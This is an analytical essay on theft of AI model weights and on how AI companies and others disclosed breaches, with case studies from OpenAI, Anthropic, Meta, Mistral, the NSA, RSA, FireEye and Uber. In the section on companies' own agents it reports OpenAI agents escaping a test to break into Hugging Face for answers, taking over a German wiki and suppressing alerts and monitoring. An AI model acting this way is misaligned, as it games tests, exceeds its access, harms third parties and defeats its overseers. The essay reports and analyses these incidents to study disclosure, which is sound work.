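### What different thieves would want

States have the most to gain from an unreleased model. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that if the model speeds up AI research, a country that has fallen behind could use it to catch up. A state could also use a copy for surveillance or weapons development. Banerjee imagines that another state might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but doubts they would be worth much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

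Criminals have weaker reasons to steal a frontier model. Banerjee argues that a thief could not make money by selling public access to one, because the developer has more chips and can run the model more cheaply. A gang could use the copy for its own attacks, but it may not need the best model. In April 2026 Liz Kendall, the UK's business secretary, warned companies that "attackers go where defences are weakest", according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government*. A free model may be good enough to attack poorly defended companies, and it is much cheaper to run. AISI estimated that a long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The last two are open-weight models. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but a gang could try many more times for the same money.

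A leaker who published the file would immediately give everyone an open-weight frontier model, including people who could never have stolen it. Banerjee notes that the developer could easily check whether a published model is its own, for example by training its own model beforehand to give a particular answer to a secret phrase.

A leak would give the model to the most people, but defenders would hear about it within hours. A theft by a spy service might give it to only a few people, and the targets might never learn of the theft. Private sales by criminals could be worse than either in one respect, because the number of users could grow without any public warning.

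### Whether protecting weights is futile

The short lag behind the frontier raises the question of whether weights are worth protecting. Strong security is expensive and can delay a company's own models. If anyone will be able to download an equivalent model within half a year, that security keeps the capability from attackers for only a few months.

AISI describes those months as preparation time, when people with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar tools. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave some of the world's largest technology companies early access to Mythos for this purpose. Two UK pilot schemes used frontier AI to help find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. If someone steals the model at the start of this period, defenders lose their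 head start and won't know it unless someone tells them.

Security also protects later models, because an intruder who stays inside a developer's systems could copy each new one as it appears and remain a few months ahead of the freely available models.

The objection applies most strongly to the value of a warning. Haigh already tells organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take old systems offline, and acknowledges that none of this advice is new. A hospital that followed this advice would be better protected whether or not anyone had stolen a model. But few organizations can work at that pace all year. If a hospital knew that attackers already had a particular model, it could justify cancelling leave, postponing other projects or disconnecting a system it had planned to replace next year. Knowing who had the model would also help, since a spy service and a ransomware gang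 would choose different targets.

A warning like that helps most while the stolen model is still better than those anyone can download. If someone copied a model three months after its release and the developer took another four months to notice, an equivalent might already be free to download, and news of the theft would add little. Even then, the thief might have used the stolen model to find unknown flaws in widely used software, and defenders who knew which model it was could use it to look for the same flaws.

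## Security incidents at AI companies and how they became known

Whether a hospital would get such a warning depends largely on the developer. AI companies have already faced similar choices after smaller incidents. Intruders have read their internal messages, partners have leaked their models, and their own AI agents have broken into other organizations. None of these incidents is a confirmed theft of a closed frontier model, but they show who tends to find out first, whom the company tells, and how the public finds out.

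### OpenAI's 2023 breach

In early 2023 a hacker got into the messaging system where OpenAI's staff discussed their work and took details about the company's technology. OpenAI told its employees and board in April. It did not tell the FBI or any other law enforcement agency, as Morris (2024) notes in *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases*. The public learned of the breach from the *New York Times* in July 2024, at least 14 months after the staff did.

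OpenAI kept its 2023 breach quiet because the hacker had stolen no customer or partner data and appeared to be a private individual with no ties to a government, according to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024).

Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, objected that a state such as China could have got in just as easily. He had written a memo titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab", which he shared with some board members after the breach, The Indian Express reports. OpenAI says the hacker reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. But the hacker found details about GPT-4 there, which a spy on the staff could have read without hacking anything.

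The silence probably did the public little harm in this case, because a hospital could have done nothing useful with the news that someone had read OpenAI's messages. The reasoning behind it is more worrying, because a theft of weights would involve no customer data either, so a company that used the same test could keep quiet about that too. OpenAI also judged the hacker to be harmless without asking the FBI, which might have had intelligence that the company lacked. OpenAI may well treat weights differently from chat messages, and it has since specifically mentioned weights when describing what an intruder did not reach.

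### Models that appeared online

In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of models whose weights it would share with researchers who applied for access. About a week later, someone posted a link to the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get round its approval process, but it continued to give researchers access.

In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared on Hugging Face, and users noticed that its answers resembled those of a model from the French developer Mistral. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that an employee of a customer with early access had leaked it. The file was a compressed, watermarked copy of an older Mistral model.

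Once the files were online, Meta and Mistral could not keep the leaks secret. They could only decide whether to confirm that the files were genuine and what to do about them. The leaks caused limited harm because Meta had always meant to share LLaMA with many researchers, and Mistral had already trained better models by the time Miqu appeared.

### Unauthorized use of Claude Mythos

In April 2026, reports emerged that outsiders were using Claude Mythos, a model Anthropic had made available only to selected organizations. The evidence is thin. Centuri's *Unauthorized Model Access*, a blog post by a company that sells AI security audits, describes a handful of people in a private online forum who used the model regularly. They reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the model for limited testing.

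Centuri's blog post attributes the access to documentation and "a person familiar with the matter". Reporters normally use that phrase for an anonymous source, so the post may have mistaken a newspaper's description of its evidence for an explanation of how the break-in happened. The post doesn't report who discovered the access, whom Anthropic told, or why.

Even if the account is right, these people took no copy of the model, so Anthropic could still cut them off. But the report suggests a weakness in releasing a dangerous model only to trusted partners. Each partner has employees and contractors whose logins might let someone else in, and the developer has to notice misuse among requests that appear to come from legitimate users.

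### Cases that reached the courts

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI's security team found a thumb-sized audio recorder plugged into the back of a television in one of its San Francisco conference rooms. Executives used the room for leadership meetings and briefings with government officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). OpenAI used its own AI models to trace the device to an engineer, fired him, and referred the matter to the FBI. Agents arrested him on 9 October, and the criminal complaint became public on 13 October.

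The complaint did not name OpenAI, but the company identified itself in a statement and offered the case as an example of how AI can help with security threats, according to The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). While the FBI was still investigating, OpenAI said it had "no indications" at that time that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. The recorder had been in the room for several days, and investigators found a similar device in a bag with the engineer's wallet and identification.

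Prosecutors have charged the engineer with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, but he has not been convicted. A court filing cited by The Indian Express alleges that he searched internal documents for information about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia, and that a Saudi royal had tried to recruit him for a new AI venture. His lawyer denies that any foreign power was involved.

OpenAI went to the FBI this time, and the public knew within two weeks of the discovery. This was probably largely because a suspect was in San Francisco, where an arrest normally leads to a public court record. An earlier case at Google became known in a similar way. In March 2024 the Justice Department announced charges against an engineer accused of stealing more than 500 confidential files, according to Quartz's *The many ways AI has been used to spill secrets*. The files concerned the data centres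 that Google uses to train and run large models. A jury convicted him in January 2026.

Prosecutions reveal some thefts by insiders, but they are less likely to reveal thefts by hackers abroad, whom US agents can rarely arrest. Calling in the police also means giving up some control over when the public finds out, so a company that wants to keep an incident quiet has a reason not to call.

### Outsiders who reported their own break-ins

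In late October 2026 the start-up Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, claimed to have broken into Anthropic, which pays outside researchers to find flaws in its systems. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that Cathedral's staff tried for a few days without success, then used AI agents, which found a way in through another company's business software in less than 12 hours. They reached meeting transcripts, salary details, job offers and Slack messages.

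Some of the Slack messages discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Cathedral told Anthropic about its findings in early October, according to Инк, and also alerted the makers of the flawed software. Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It disconnected the affected services until their suppliers had fixed the flaws. UA.News' *Cathedral startup gained access to Anthropic data in under 12 hours* notes that Anthropic also informed federal officials at some point.

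The public heard about the break-in from the *Washington Post*, which had seen a draft of Cathedral's report. 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*, a Bulgarian news report, dates the story to 26 October, about three weeks after Cathedral told Anthropic. Anthropic gives no reason in press accounts for not announcing the incident. Waiting made sense because many other companies use the same software, and an early announcement could have helped criminals attack them.

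Anthropic also had a commercial reason to prefer silence. The story appeared only hours after the company filed to sell shares to the public, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *Anthropic 12 saatten kısa bir sürede yapay zeka girişimi tarafından hacklendi*. Investors would have wanted to know about the break-in before they bought shares, but nothing in these accounts shows that the sale influenced Anthropic's decision.

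Anthropic and Cathedral disagree about how serious the incident was. Anthropic says the agents reached a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details for some customers and partners, but did not reach source code, weights or customers' conversations with Claude. It accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the risk to national security and of breaking the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services to the US government, so it benefits if the incident seems alarming, and Anthropic benefits if it seems minor. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings and called them serious, though he did not claim that the weights were at risk.

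Anthropic complained about undisclosed activity, which suggests that it had records of more than Cathedral had reported. If so, its logs were good enough to reconstruct at least part of an intrusion. But those logs covered ordinary office software, and the intruders were not trying to stay hidden for months.

In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI used one of Anthropic's models to get into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. From there they got into some of OpenAI's internal systems, including the repository that holds most of its code. OpenAI says that the weights are not kept there. It thanked the researchers for sharing their findings and took steps to prevent a repeat.

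Cathedral and Hacktron both reported the break-ins they had carried out, which a spy service would not have done. Without Cathedral's report, Anthropic would have had to rely on its own alerts to detect the access. OpenAI thanked Hacktron, which suggests that OpenAI learned at least some of what had happened from Hacktron.

### Attacks by the companies' own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test of how well they could exploit software flaws and broke into Hugging Face, apparently to look for the test's answers. Nobody stole weights, but the attack shows how an AI company behaves when it holds evidence missing from another organization's investigation.

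Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions the intruder took between 9 and 13 July, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. It disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days after the last recorded action, without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI publicly identified them as its own five days later, on 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing, triggering ‘unprecedented’ breach*.

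In its complaint against OpenAI, California says that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face as a concerned customer after Hugging Face's announcement, according to the activist news site YAC News in *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026). OpenAI might not yet have known that the agents were its own, in which case its monitoring had missed a two-and-a-half-day attack by about 700 of its agents. Or it might have suspected this and kept quiet while it checked, in which case it took up to five days to tell Hugging Face, which is still quick compared with the other incidents.

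According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it was not monitoring its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. Better monitoring did not fully solve the problem. When another agent escaped from a test environment on 20 September, OpenAI noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for two more hours before anyone intervened, according to California's complaint. In October, OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and turn off monitoring. A thief who gained control of such an agent might be able to do the same.

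The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes the allegation but not when OpenAI learned of the access or told Australia, so it is unclear how promptly the company warned the government.

A case from the spring of 2026, when OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki, gives clearer evidence of a deliberate choice. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* recounts that company officials knew about the takeover and decided not to disclose it. Reuters revealed it in September. OpenAI then said that it had not considered the takeover a security incident, and that the takeover resembled behaviour the company had already reported. OpenAI also acknowledged an intrusion by its agents into RubyGems, a library of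 software packages, only after outsiders had reported it.

OpenAI could keep the takeover private without denying it, by deciding that it did not warrant an announcement. A developer could decide the same about inconclusive evidence that its model weights had been stolen.

OpenAI and other AI companies often disclosed agents' escapes weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that reported such incidents months later.

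In September 2026 OpenAI adopted rules for disclosing what it calls misalignment, meaning behaviour its developers did not intend. It conceded that its disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", partly because it often waited to combine several incidents in one report, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Any employee can now propose an incident for publication, but senior safety staff decide whether to investigate it further. OpenAI published six new reports at the same time, including one about an incident from October 2025. The rules cover how its models behave, so they would not require it to disclose that an outsider had stolen one. OpenAI is separately working on proposals for reporting security incidents to the US government.

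Anthropic was more forthcoming about the 2025 espionage campaign that relied on Claude. It first warned the affected organizations and the authorities, then published a detailed account about two months after discovering the attacks. SFist's *Anthropic Says Its AI Chatbot Was Used By Chinese Hackers* (2025) reports that Anthropic did so because it thought other attackers would probably copy the methods and defenders could prepare if they knew about them.

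Publishing that account helped the public, but it was easier for Anthropic than admitting to a theft of its weights would be. The attackers had broken into other organizations, and Anthropic's monitoring had caught them. SFist saw "a little bit of bragging" in the announcement. A company announcing the theft of its own model would have no such success to report.

### California's lawsuit

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and had misled people about its safety. The state says OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. When the state filed the suit, OpenAI had publicly reported 27 such incidents, which is at most a third of the total if both figures are right.

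These were not 80 successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. But California attributes the higher figure to OpenAI, and the company did not dispute it in the replies quoted in NPR and the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, objected that the lawsuit appeared to single OpenAI out over a problem every major AI lab had identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports on the Hugging Face incident and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep sharing information with the attorney general.

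California and OpenAI disagree about how much information the company has shared. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's accusation that OpenAI withheld "the full universe of incidents" and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. The attorney general's office argues that the known attacks may be "the tip of the iceberg" because OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The attorney general is suing OpenAI and so has reason to present its conduct in the worst light, while OpenAI has reason to share as little as it can because the office might use the material against it in court.

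The state's complaint also claims that OpenAI notified dozens of organizations that its agents had got into their systems, and that most of these incidents had not been public, according to the Russian business outlet Inc. Russia (2026). Telling a system's owner privately may be enough if the agent did no damage and the owner can fix the flaw. But this works only if the company knows whom to tell, which it would not after a theft of weights.

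By November, OpenAI had made public 27 of the 80 incidents, or about 34%. This is a rare estimate of how often an AI company discloses the incidents it knows about. It is close to the invented 30% chance of disclosure after detection used in the earlier calculation of how much evidence public silence provides, but the chance could be different for weight theft. It could be higher, because many of the 80 incidents may have been too minor to announce, whereas staff, investigators or officials might talk about a stolen frontier model. It could also be lower, because OpenAI disclosed some of the 27 under heavy scrutiny after the Hugging Face attack, and a developer would face no such pressure over a theft that nobody outside the company suspected.

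### What employees say about speed and security

Some OpenAI employees had complained about the company's security before ChatGPT existed. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that employees took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, and that some came to believe management cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic, The Indian Express reports. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". David Robinson, who oversaw transparency work in OpenAI's safety team until September, said that time pressure made it hard to be careful enough and continued even as security improved, according to a Vox report summarized by the Lebanese news site Lebanon24.

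Three people also told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the isolated environments where it tests models. They said employees often modified these tools without checking whether the changes had created a weakness. Their account fits a July 2026 incident in which, according to California, agents reached the internet through a shared service that OpenAI had misconfigured.

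OpenAI replied that it is one of the most targeted organizations in the world and invests heavily in defending itself against insiders, criminals and states. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly and has restricted access to sensitive work. One of Reuters' sources said an executive moved a quarter of OpenAI's production engineers to security work in August. OpenAI announced more security improvements after Reuters asked it about the complaints.

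Most of the critics are anonymous, and people who left unhappy may be more willing than satisfied ones to talk to reporters. Some of the problems they describe may also have been fixed. But management probably wouldn't move a quarter of the production engineers in response to complaints it thought were baseless. DePue's claim about AI leaders in general is harder to accept. Anthropic did delay training a model so that it could protect the weights better, so such a delay is at least possible, even for a company in a close race.

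Disclosure can depend on employees, because they may be the only people outside management who know about an incident. The public might never have heard of the 2023 breach if nobody with inside knowledge had spoken to the press. Speaking out can be risky, though. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in 2024, and Morris cites a report that it did so for allegedly leaking information to journalists. OpenAI says the dismissal was unrelated to his security memo. California now accuses the company of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, but the court has yet to examine the accusation.

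### How the news got out

The table compares the main cases, including the 2026 breach at Fireworks AI, where intruders accessed some customers' unfinished models. The delay is the time between the company learning of the incident and the public learning of it, as far as the dates are known.

| Incident | What outsiders or agents reached | First known to notice | First to tell the public | Delay |
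|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI messages, 2023 | Details of its technology | Not reported | The press | At least 14 months |
| Meta's LLaMA, 2023 | Weights | People who saw the link | The leaker | None |
| Mistral's Miqu, 2024 | Weights of an older model | Users of Hugging Face | The leaker | None |
| Espionage with Claude, 2025 | Other organizations' data | Anthropic | Anthropic | About 2 months |
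| Claude Mythos, 2026 | Use of the model | Not reported | Not clear | Unknown |
| German wiki, 2026 | A dormant website | Not reported | The press | Months |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Its servers and five datasets | Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Days |
| OpenAI recorder, 2026 | Possibly conversations | OpenAI | Prosecutors | 13 days |
| Cathedral at Anthropic, 2026 | Slack messages and office data | Anthropic, at least in part | The press | About 3 weeks |
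| Fireworks AI, 2026 | Unfinished models | Fireworks | Fireworks | 34 days until it mentioned models |

A frontier model's developer was the first to tell the public in only one of these cases, the espionage campaign, where the intruders had attacked other organizations. In the other cases where the source is clear, the public learned of the incident from a leaker, a reporter, a prosecutor or another company. This doesn't prove that developers would hide a theft of weights, and in several cases they had already told the authorities or the people affected.

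The table includes only incidents that somebody revealed, so it cannot show what share of all incidents became public. It probably also makes disclosure look faster than it is, because recent incidents with long delays are still missing. If an AI company discovered a breach in October 2026 and the news took as long to emerge as it did after OpenAI's 2023 breach, the public would hear of it in December 2027 at the earliest.

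## Stolen hacking tools and security secrets outside AI

Organizations outside AI have also had to decide whom to warn after losing material that thieves could use against third parties. The US National Security Agency (NSA) lost hacking tools, the security company RSA lost data that helped protect its customers' logins, and FireEye, another security company, lost software that imitates real attackers. Uber lost personal records, which are less like model weights, but its case shows in unusual detail how a company hid a theft from the authorities.

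### The NSA's tools and WannaCry

In August 2016, a group called the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools online. The agency had known for about three years that outsiders might have found these first tools. NSA officials told investigators that an employee or contractor had mistakenly left them exposed during an operation and soon admitted it, according to Security Affairs. The agency did not tell the companies whose products the tools could attack. It adjusted its sensors to detect anyone else using the tools, according to iTnews' *Probe of NSA hacking tools leak points to an own goal*. The companies fixed the flaws only after the Shadow Brokers released the tools.

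A more dangerous tool, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows. The NSA used it for more than five years, although some officials had discussed whether to tell Microsoft about the flaw. One former employee called the intelligence it produced "unreal", according to a *Washington Post* investigation reprinted in the *Daily Herald* as *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*. When the NSA learned that someone had stolen EternalBlue, it warned Microsoft privately, and Microsoft prepared a fix.

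| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft releases the fix | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry begins to spread | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya begins to spread | 105 |

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. SC Magazine reported that it infected more than 300,000 computers, and Fortune (2017) reported that it reached at least 150 countries. It also disrupted British hospitals. NotPetya, which used the same stolen hacking tool, started in Ukraine and caused billions of dollars of damage to companies around the world.

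The private warning to Microsoft helped. Without it, the Shadow Brokers would have published a working tool before a fix existed. But many WannaCry victims had not installed the fix, which had been available for 59 days. Mike McNerney, a former Pentagon cybersecurity official, told the *Washington Post* that the process of informing Microsoft had worked, but that no senior official had told the world how serious the flaw was. A public warning in March might have persuaded more organizations to update. It might also have alerted criminals to the flaw, though they got a working tool a month later anyway.

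A louder warning would not have prevented all the damage. NotPetya struck 105 days after the fix was released, and after WannaCry had made the danger clear to everyone. It could also spread with stolen passwords, so an updated computer was still at risk if others on its network had not been updated.

An article in The Conversation concludes that many more people would have had time to update their systems if the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier. But the agency would have lost a valuable source of intelligence. Richard Ledgett, who had just retired as its deputy director, said that disclosing every flaw would amount to "unilateral disarmament". That argument is weaker once a tool has been stolen. Lawfare's *The NSA's Hubris and the Shadow Brokers 0-day* accepts that the NSA may sometimes keep a flaw secret if it is confident that nobody else knows of it, but argues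 that it must tell the manufacturer once it suspects that an adversary has the tool.

The NSA's interests had also changed by the time it issued warnings. According to a former senior official, the government decided to alert the affected companies because the Shadow Brokers' first release had already reduced the tools' intelligence value. By contrast, an AI developer whose weights have been secretly stolen still has a reason to keep quiet, because its reputation and valuation depend on nobody finding out.

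### RSA's partial warning

RSA's SecurID tokens displayed a constantly changing code that employees typed in to prove who they were. On 17 March 2011, RSA's executive chairman, Art Coviello, wrote in an open letter that intruders had taken "certain information" about the product, eWeek reported. He was confident, according to Finextra, that the stolen information did not enable a "successful direct attack" on any SecurID customer, but he acknowledged that it might weaken the tokens' protection against a broader attack.

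In May intruders used the stolen information in an attack on Lockheed Martin, a major US defence contractor. RSA confirmed this on 2 June, 11 weeks after the first letter, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). It then offered new tokens to customers mainly concerned with protecting intellectual property and corporate networks. Lockheed said it had thwarted the attack. SC Magazine's *RSA confirms Lockheed hack linked to SecurID breach* notes that this was the only confirmed use of the stolen data, but that security experts doubted that Lockheed had revealed the full extent of the intrusion.

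A fuller warning in March could have let Lockheed replace its tokens before the attack. When RSA offered replacements in June, Lockheed expected to finish replacing 45,000 tokens by the following week, according to Dark Reading's *RSA Offers SecurID Token Replacement For Customers In Wake Of Lockheed Hack*. Replacing every customer's tokens, as many as 40 million, would have taken longer and cost about $52 million, based on an analyst's figure of $1.30 each. But RSA could have started with defence contractors, which were obvious targets for a capable spy.

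RSA still had not said exactly what the intruders took. Richard Stiennon, a security analyst, complained that customers knew too little to protect themselves. *RSA Breach Fallout?* (2011), a post on a Columbia University computer science site, had made a similar complaint in late May, before RSA confirmed the connection. Coviello maintained that the security measures RSA had already recommended would give customers a high level of protection, according to Channel Insider's *RSA to Reissue SecurID Tokens*. Withholding the details may also have kept them from other hackers, though those hackers probably could not have used the details without the stolen data.

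The thief could learn from the March letter that RSA had noticed the theft, so RSA kept few of the benefits of secrecy. The letter was also too vague to be much use to customers as a warning. Similarly, an AI developer could truthfully announce the loss of "some information relating to our models", but a hospital reading the announcement wouldn't know whether to do anything.

### FireEye's prompt warning

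FireEye broke into its clients' networks, with their permission, to find weaknesses. On 8 December 2020 it announced that hackers had stolen the tools it used for this work, and that it believed a state was responsible. It did not know whether the thief would use the tools or publish them. According to *FireEye Hacked* (Schneier, 2020), the company said that none of the tools relied on flaws unknown to software makers, and that it had developed more than 300 countermeasures. It published these countermeasures, which included ways to detect the stolen tools, for anyone to use.

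Other organizations could act on this immediately. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Alert* advised them to look for vulnerable software, especially on internet-connected equipment, update it as soon as possible, and require a second proof of identity for remote logins. FireEye had seen no evidence that anyone had used the tools, according to Vumetric's *FireEye Cyberattack Compromises Red-Team Security Tools* (2020). So the warning apparently arrived in time, though nobody can tell how many attacks it prevented or whether the thief meant to use the tools.

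FireEye did not announce the theft immediately. According to the security firm Anomali, an unnamed source told Reuters that the company had been resetting passwords for two weeks before the announcement. If FireEye used those two weeks to prepare its countermeasures, the delay probably made the warning more useful.

The investigation also uncovered the SolarWinds espionage operation, which had reached its victims through the same widely used software. Cisco Talos noted that by 14 December the operation was public and the US government had issued an emergency directive about it. Other victims could then search for intruders they had missed for months. Similarly, a developer that discovered its weights had been stolen might have the first evidence of a break-in at a competitor. If it kept quiet, the thief could go on copying the competitor's models too.

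FireEye's shares fell by more than 7% in after-hours trading on the day it announced the theft, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). But disclosing a theft was easier for FireEye than it would be for most AI developers. Its business was responding to break-ins, so a competent response could impress customers, and it could offer them countermeasures when it announced the theft.

### Uber's concealed breach

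Uber suffered a data breach in 2014, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, was investigating its security practices. On 4 November 2016 Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified to the FTC about those practices. Ten days later, hackers emailed him, saying they had stolen data from Uber and demanding money. Employees soon verified that the hackers had stolen records on about 57 million users, along with 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

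Sullivan told a subordinate that they "can't let this get out", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through its bug bounty programme, which is meant to reward researchers who report flaws responsibly. In return, the hackers signed agreements to keep quiet that falsely stated they had taken no data. Sullivan told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, about the agreements but did not tell the company's general counsel.

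Uber kept the breach secret until its management changed. Dara Khosrowshahi became chief executive in 2017, and Sullivan misled him about the breach. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and disclosed the breach on 21 November 2017, just over a year after Uber learned of it.

In 2018, Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber*, 2018). In August 2017, the FTC had announced a settlement over the earlier breach without knowing about the new one. After learning of it, the FTC withdrew that agreement and imposed stricter terms (FTC, 2018). Uber later avoided prosecution by helping prosecutors with their case against Sullivan.

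In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and concealing a felony. He received three years' probation and a $50,000 fine. On appeal, he argued that the confidentiality agreement had authorized the hackers' access after the fact. The appeals court rejected this argument (opinion in *Appendix to the Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026), and the U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear his case on 29 June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

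An earlier warning would have given the affected drivers and passengers an extra year to watch for fraud, and the FTC would have known about the breach before agreeing to the first settlement. It may also have protected the hackers' next victim, Lynda.com, a training website owned by LinkedIn, but that is less certain. The Justice Department said the cover-up left the hackers free to attack Lynda.com. But they sent LinkedIn their demand on 11 December 2016, only 27 days after they first contacted Uber, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Florida Man And Canadian National Plead Guilty To Hacking/Extortion Conspiracy*. Uber did not identify them until January, so the FBI would have had to find them faster, although even a warning that they were targeting other companies might have helped.

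The Uber case is an imperfect guide to weight theft. Sullivan committed obstruction because he misled an agency that was already investigating the company, and Uber had to notify people because the hackers took personal data, which a theft of weights alone would not involve. The case is more relevant as an example of secrecy. Uber hid the theft for a year, although its staff had verified it and the chief executive had heard of the agreement with the hackers. This took only a small group that controlled the investigation and a label that made the theft look like authorized research.

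### What defenders could do about a stolen model

Each of these thefts had a remedy that would not work for a stolen model. Microsoft could fix the Windows flaw that EternalBlue exploited, RSA could replace its tokens, and FireEye could publish ways to recognize its tools. No software update makes a stolen model harmless, because if defenders fix one flaw, attackers can use the model to look for another. Rules for detecting particular tools would also miss many of its attacks, because the model can write new code for each one. Anomali pointed out that attackers could customize even FireEye's tools.

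Still, the developer could do something close to what FireEye did. It could use its own copy of the model to look for flaws in widely used software that a thief would be likely to find, and report them privately to the software's maintainers. They could then fix some of the flaws before the thief used them. This would not find every flaw, since the same model can find different ones on different attempts, but each fix would protect everyone who installed it.

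If told of a theft, hospitals and banks could install updates faster and watch more closely for intruders. If the stolen model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons, companies that sell synthetic DNA or dangerous chemicals could check their customers more strictly. Firms that rent out AI chips could look for new customers running an unfamiliar model of about the same size as the stolen one. The DNA suppliers and chip firms may be especially worth telling, because there are far fewer of them than hospitals and each can protect many people.

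They would need more detail than RSA gave its customers before they could act. A useful warning would name the model, describe its most dangerous abilities, and give the approximate date of the copying and the suspected type of thief. The developer could leave out how the thief got in, unless other companies had the same weakness. Even an uncertain warning could help if the developer made the uncertainty clear. FireEye, for example, said it did not know what the thief planned to do with its tools.

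WannaCry suggests that general advice to be careful after a model is stolen would achieve little. An organization that failed to install one important update in 59 days may not be able to improve its entire security in response to a warning. Such organizations often have too few staff, or have old machines that are hard to update. Warnings also become less effective each time nothing happens after one. Fixes that install themselves, however, would protect even organizations that never heard the warning.

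### When waiting is justified

Immediate publicity can do harm. If the NSA had publicly described the Windows flaw before Microsoft had a fix, it would have alerted criminals to the flaw. A developer that used its own copy of a stolen model to find serious software flaws would have the same reason to wait until fixes were available. This reason justifies withholding only the details of the flaws, so the developer could announce the theft itself much sooner.

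Another reason to wait is to watch the thief. By monitoring for its exposed tools, the NSA might have learned which targets foreign spies were attacking and helped to defend them. Investigators who found the machines running a stolen model could also learn a lot by watching them. If the thief heard about the investigation, they might move the copy, destroy evidence or publish the file. But the NSA could use its sensors to search for particular tools, whereas a developer has no reliable way to detect a model running on someone else's hardware. Unless investigators already have a lead, the thief might not reveal themselves until after an attack.

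LinkedIn's response to the Uber hackers shows that a company can investigate a theft without keeping it secret for a year. It tried to identify them by drawing them into negotiations over payment, and it told Lynda.com's users about the breach in December 2016, the month it received the demand, according to The New York Times' *2 Plead Guilty in 2016 Uber and Lynda.com Hacks*. Hellard writes in *Two men plead guilty to 2016 Uber and LinkedIn hacks* that LinkedIn also told the authorities immediately, but the Justice Department says LinkedIn hoped to notify them after identifying the extortionist. The attempt to identify the hackers failed because they stopped communicating in January.

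A made-up example shows when delaying a warning might be worth it. Suppose that a thief with a stolen model would successfully attack 60 hospitals over six months, ten each month, if nobody warned them. Suppose also that 40% of hospitals act on a warning and that doing so halves their risk. An immediate warning would prevent 20% of the attacks, leaving 48. If the warning came after two months, 20 attacks would already have happened and 32 more would follow, for a total of 52, four more than with an immediate warning.

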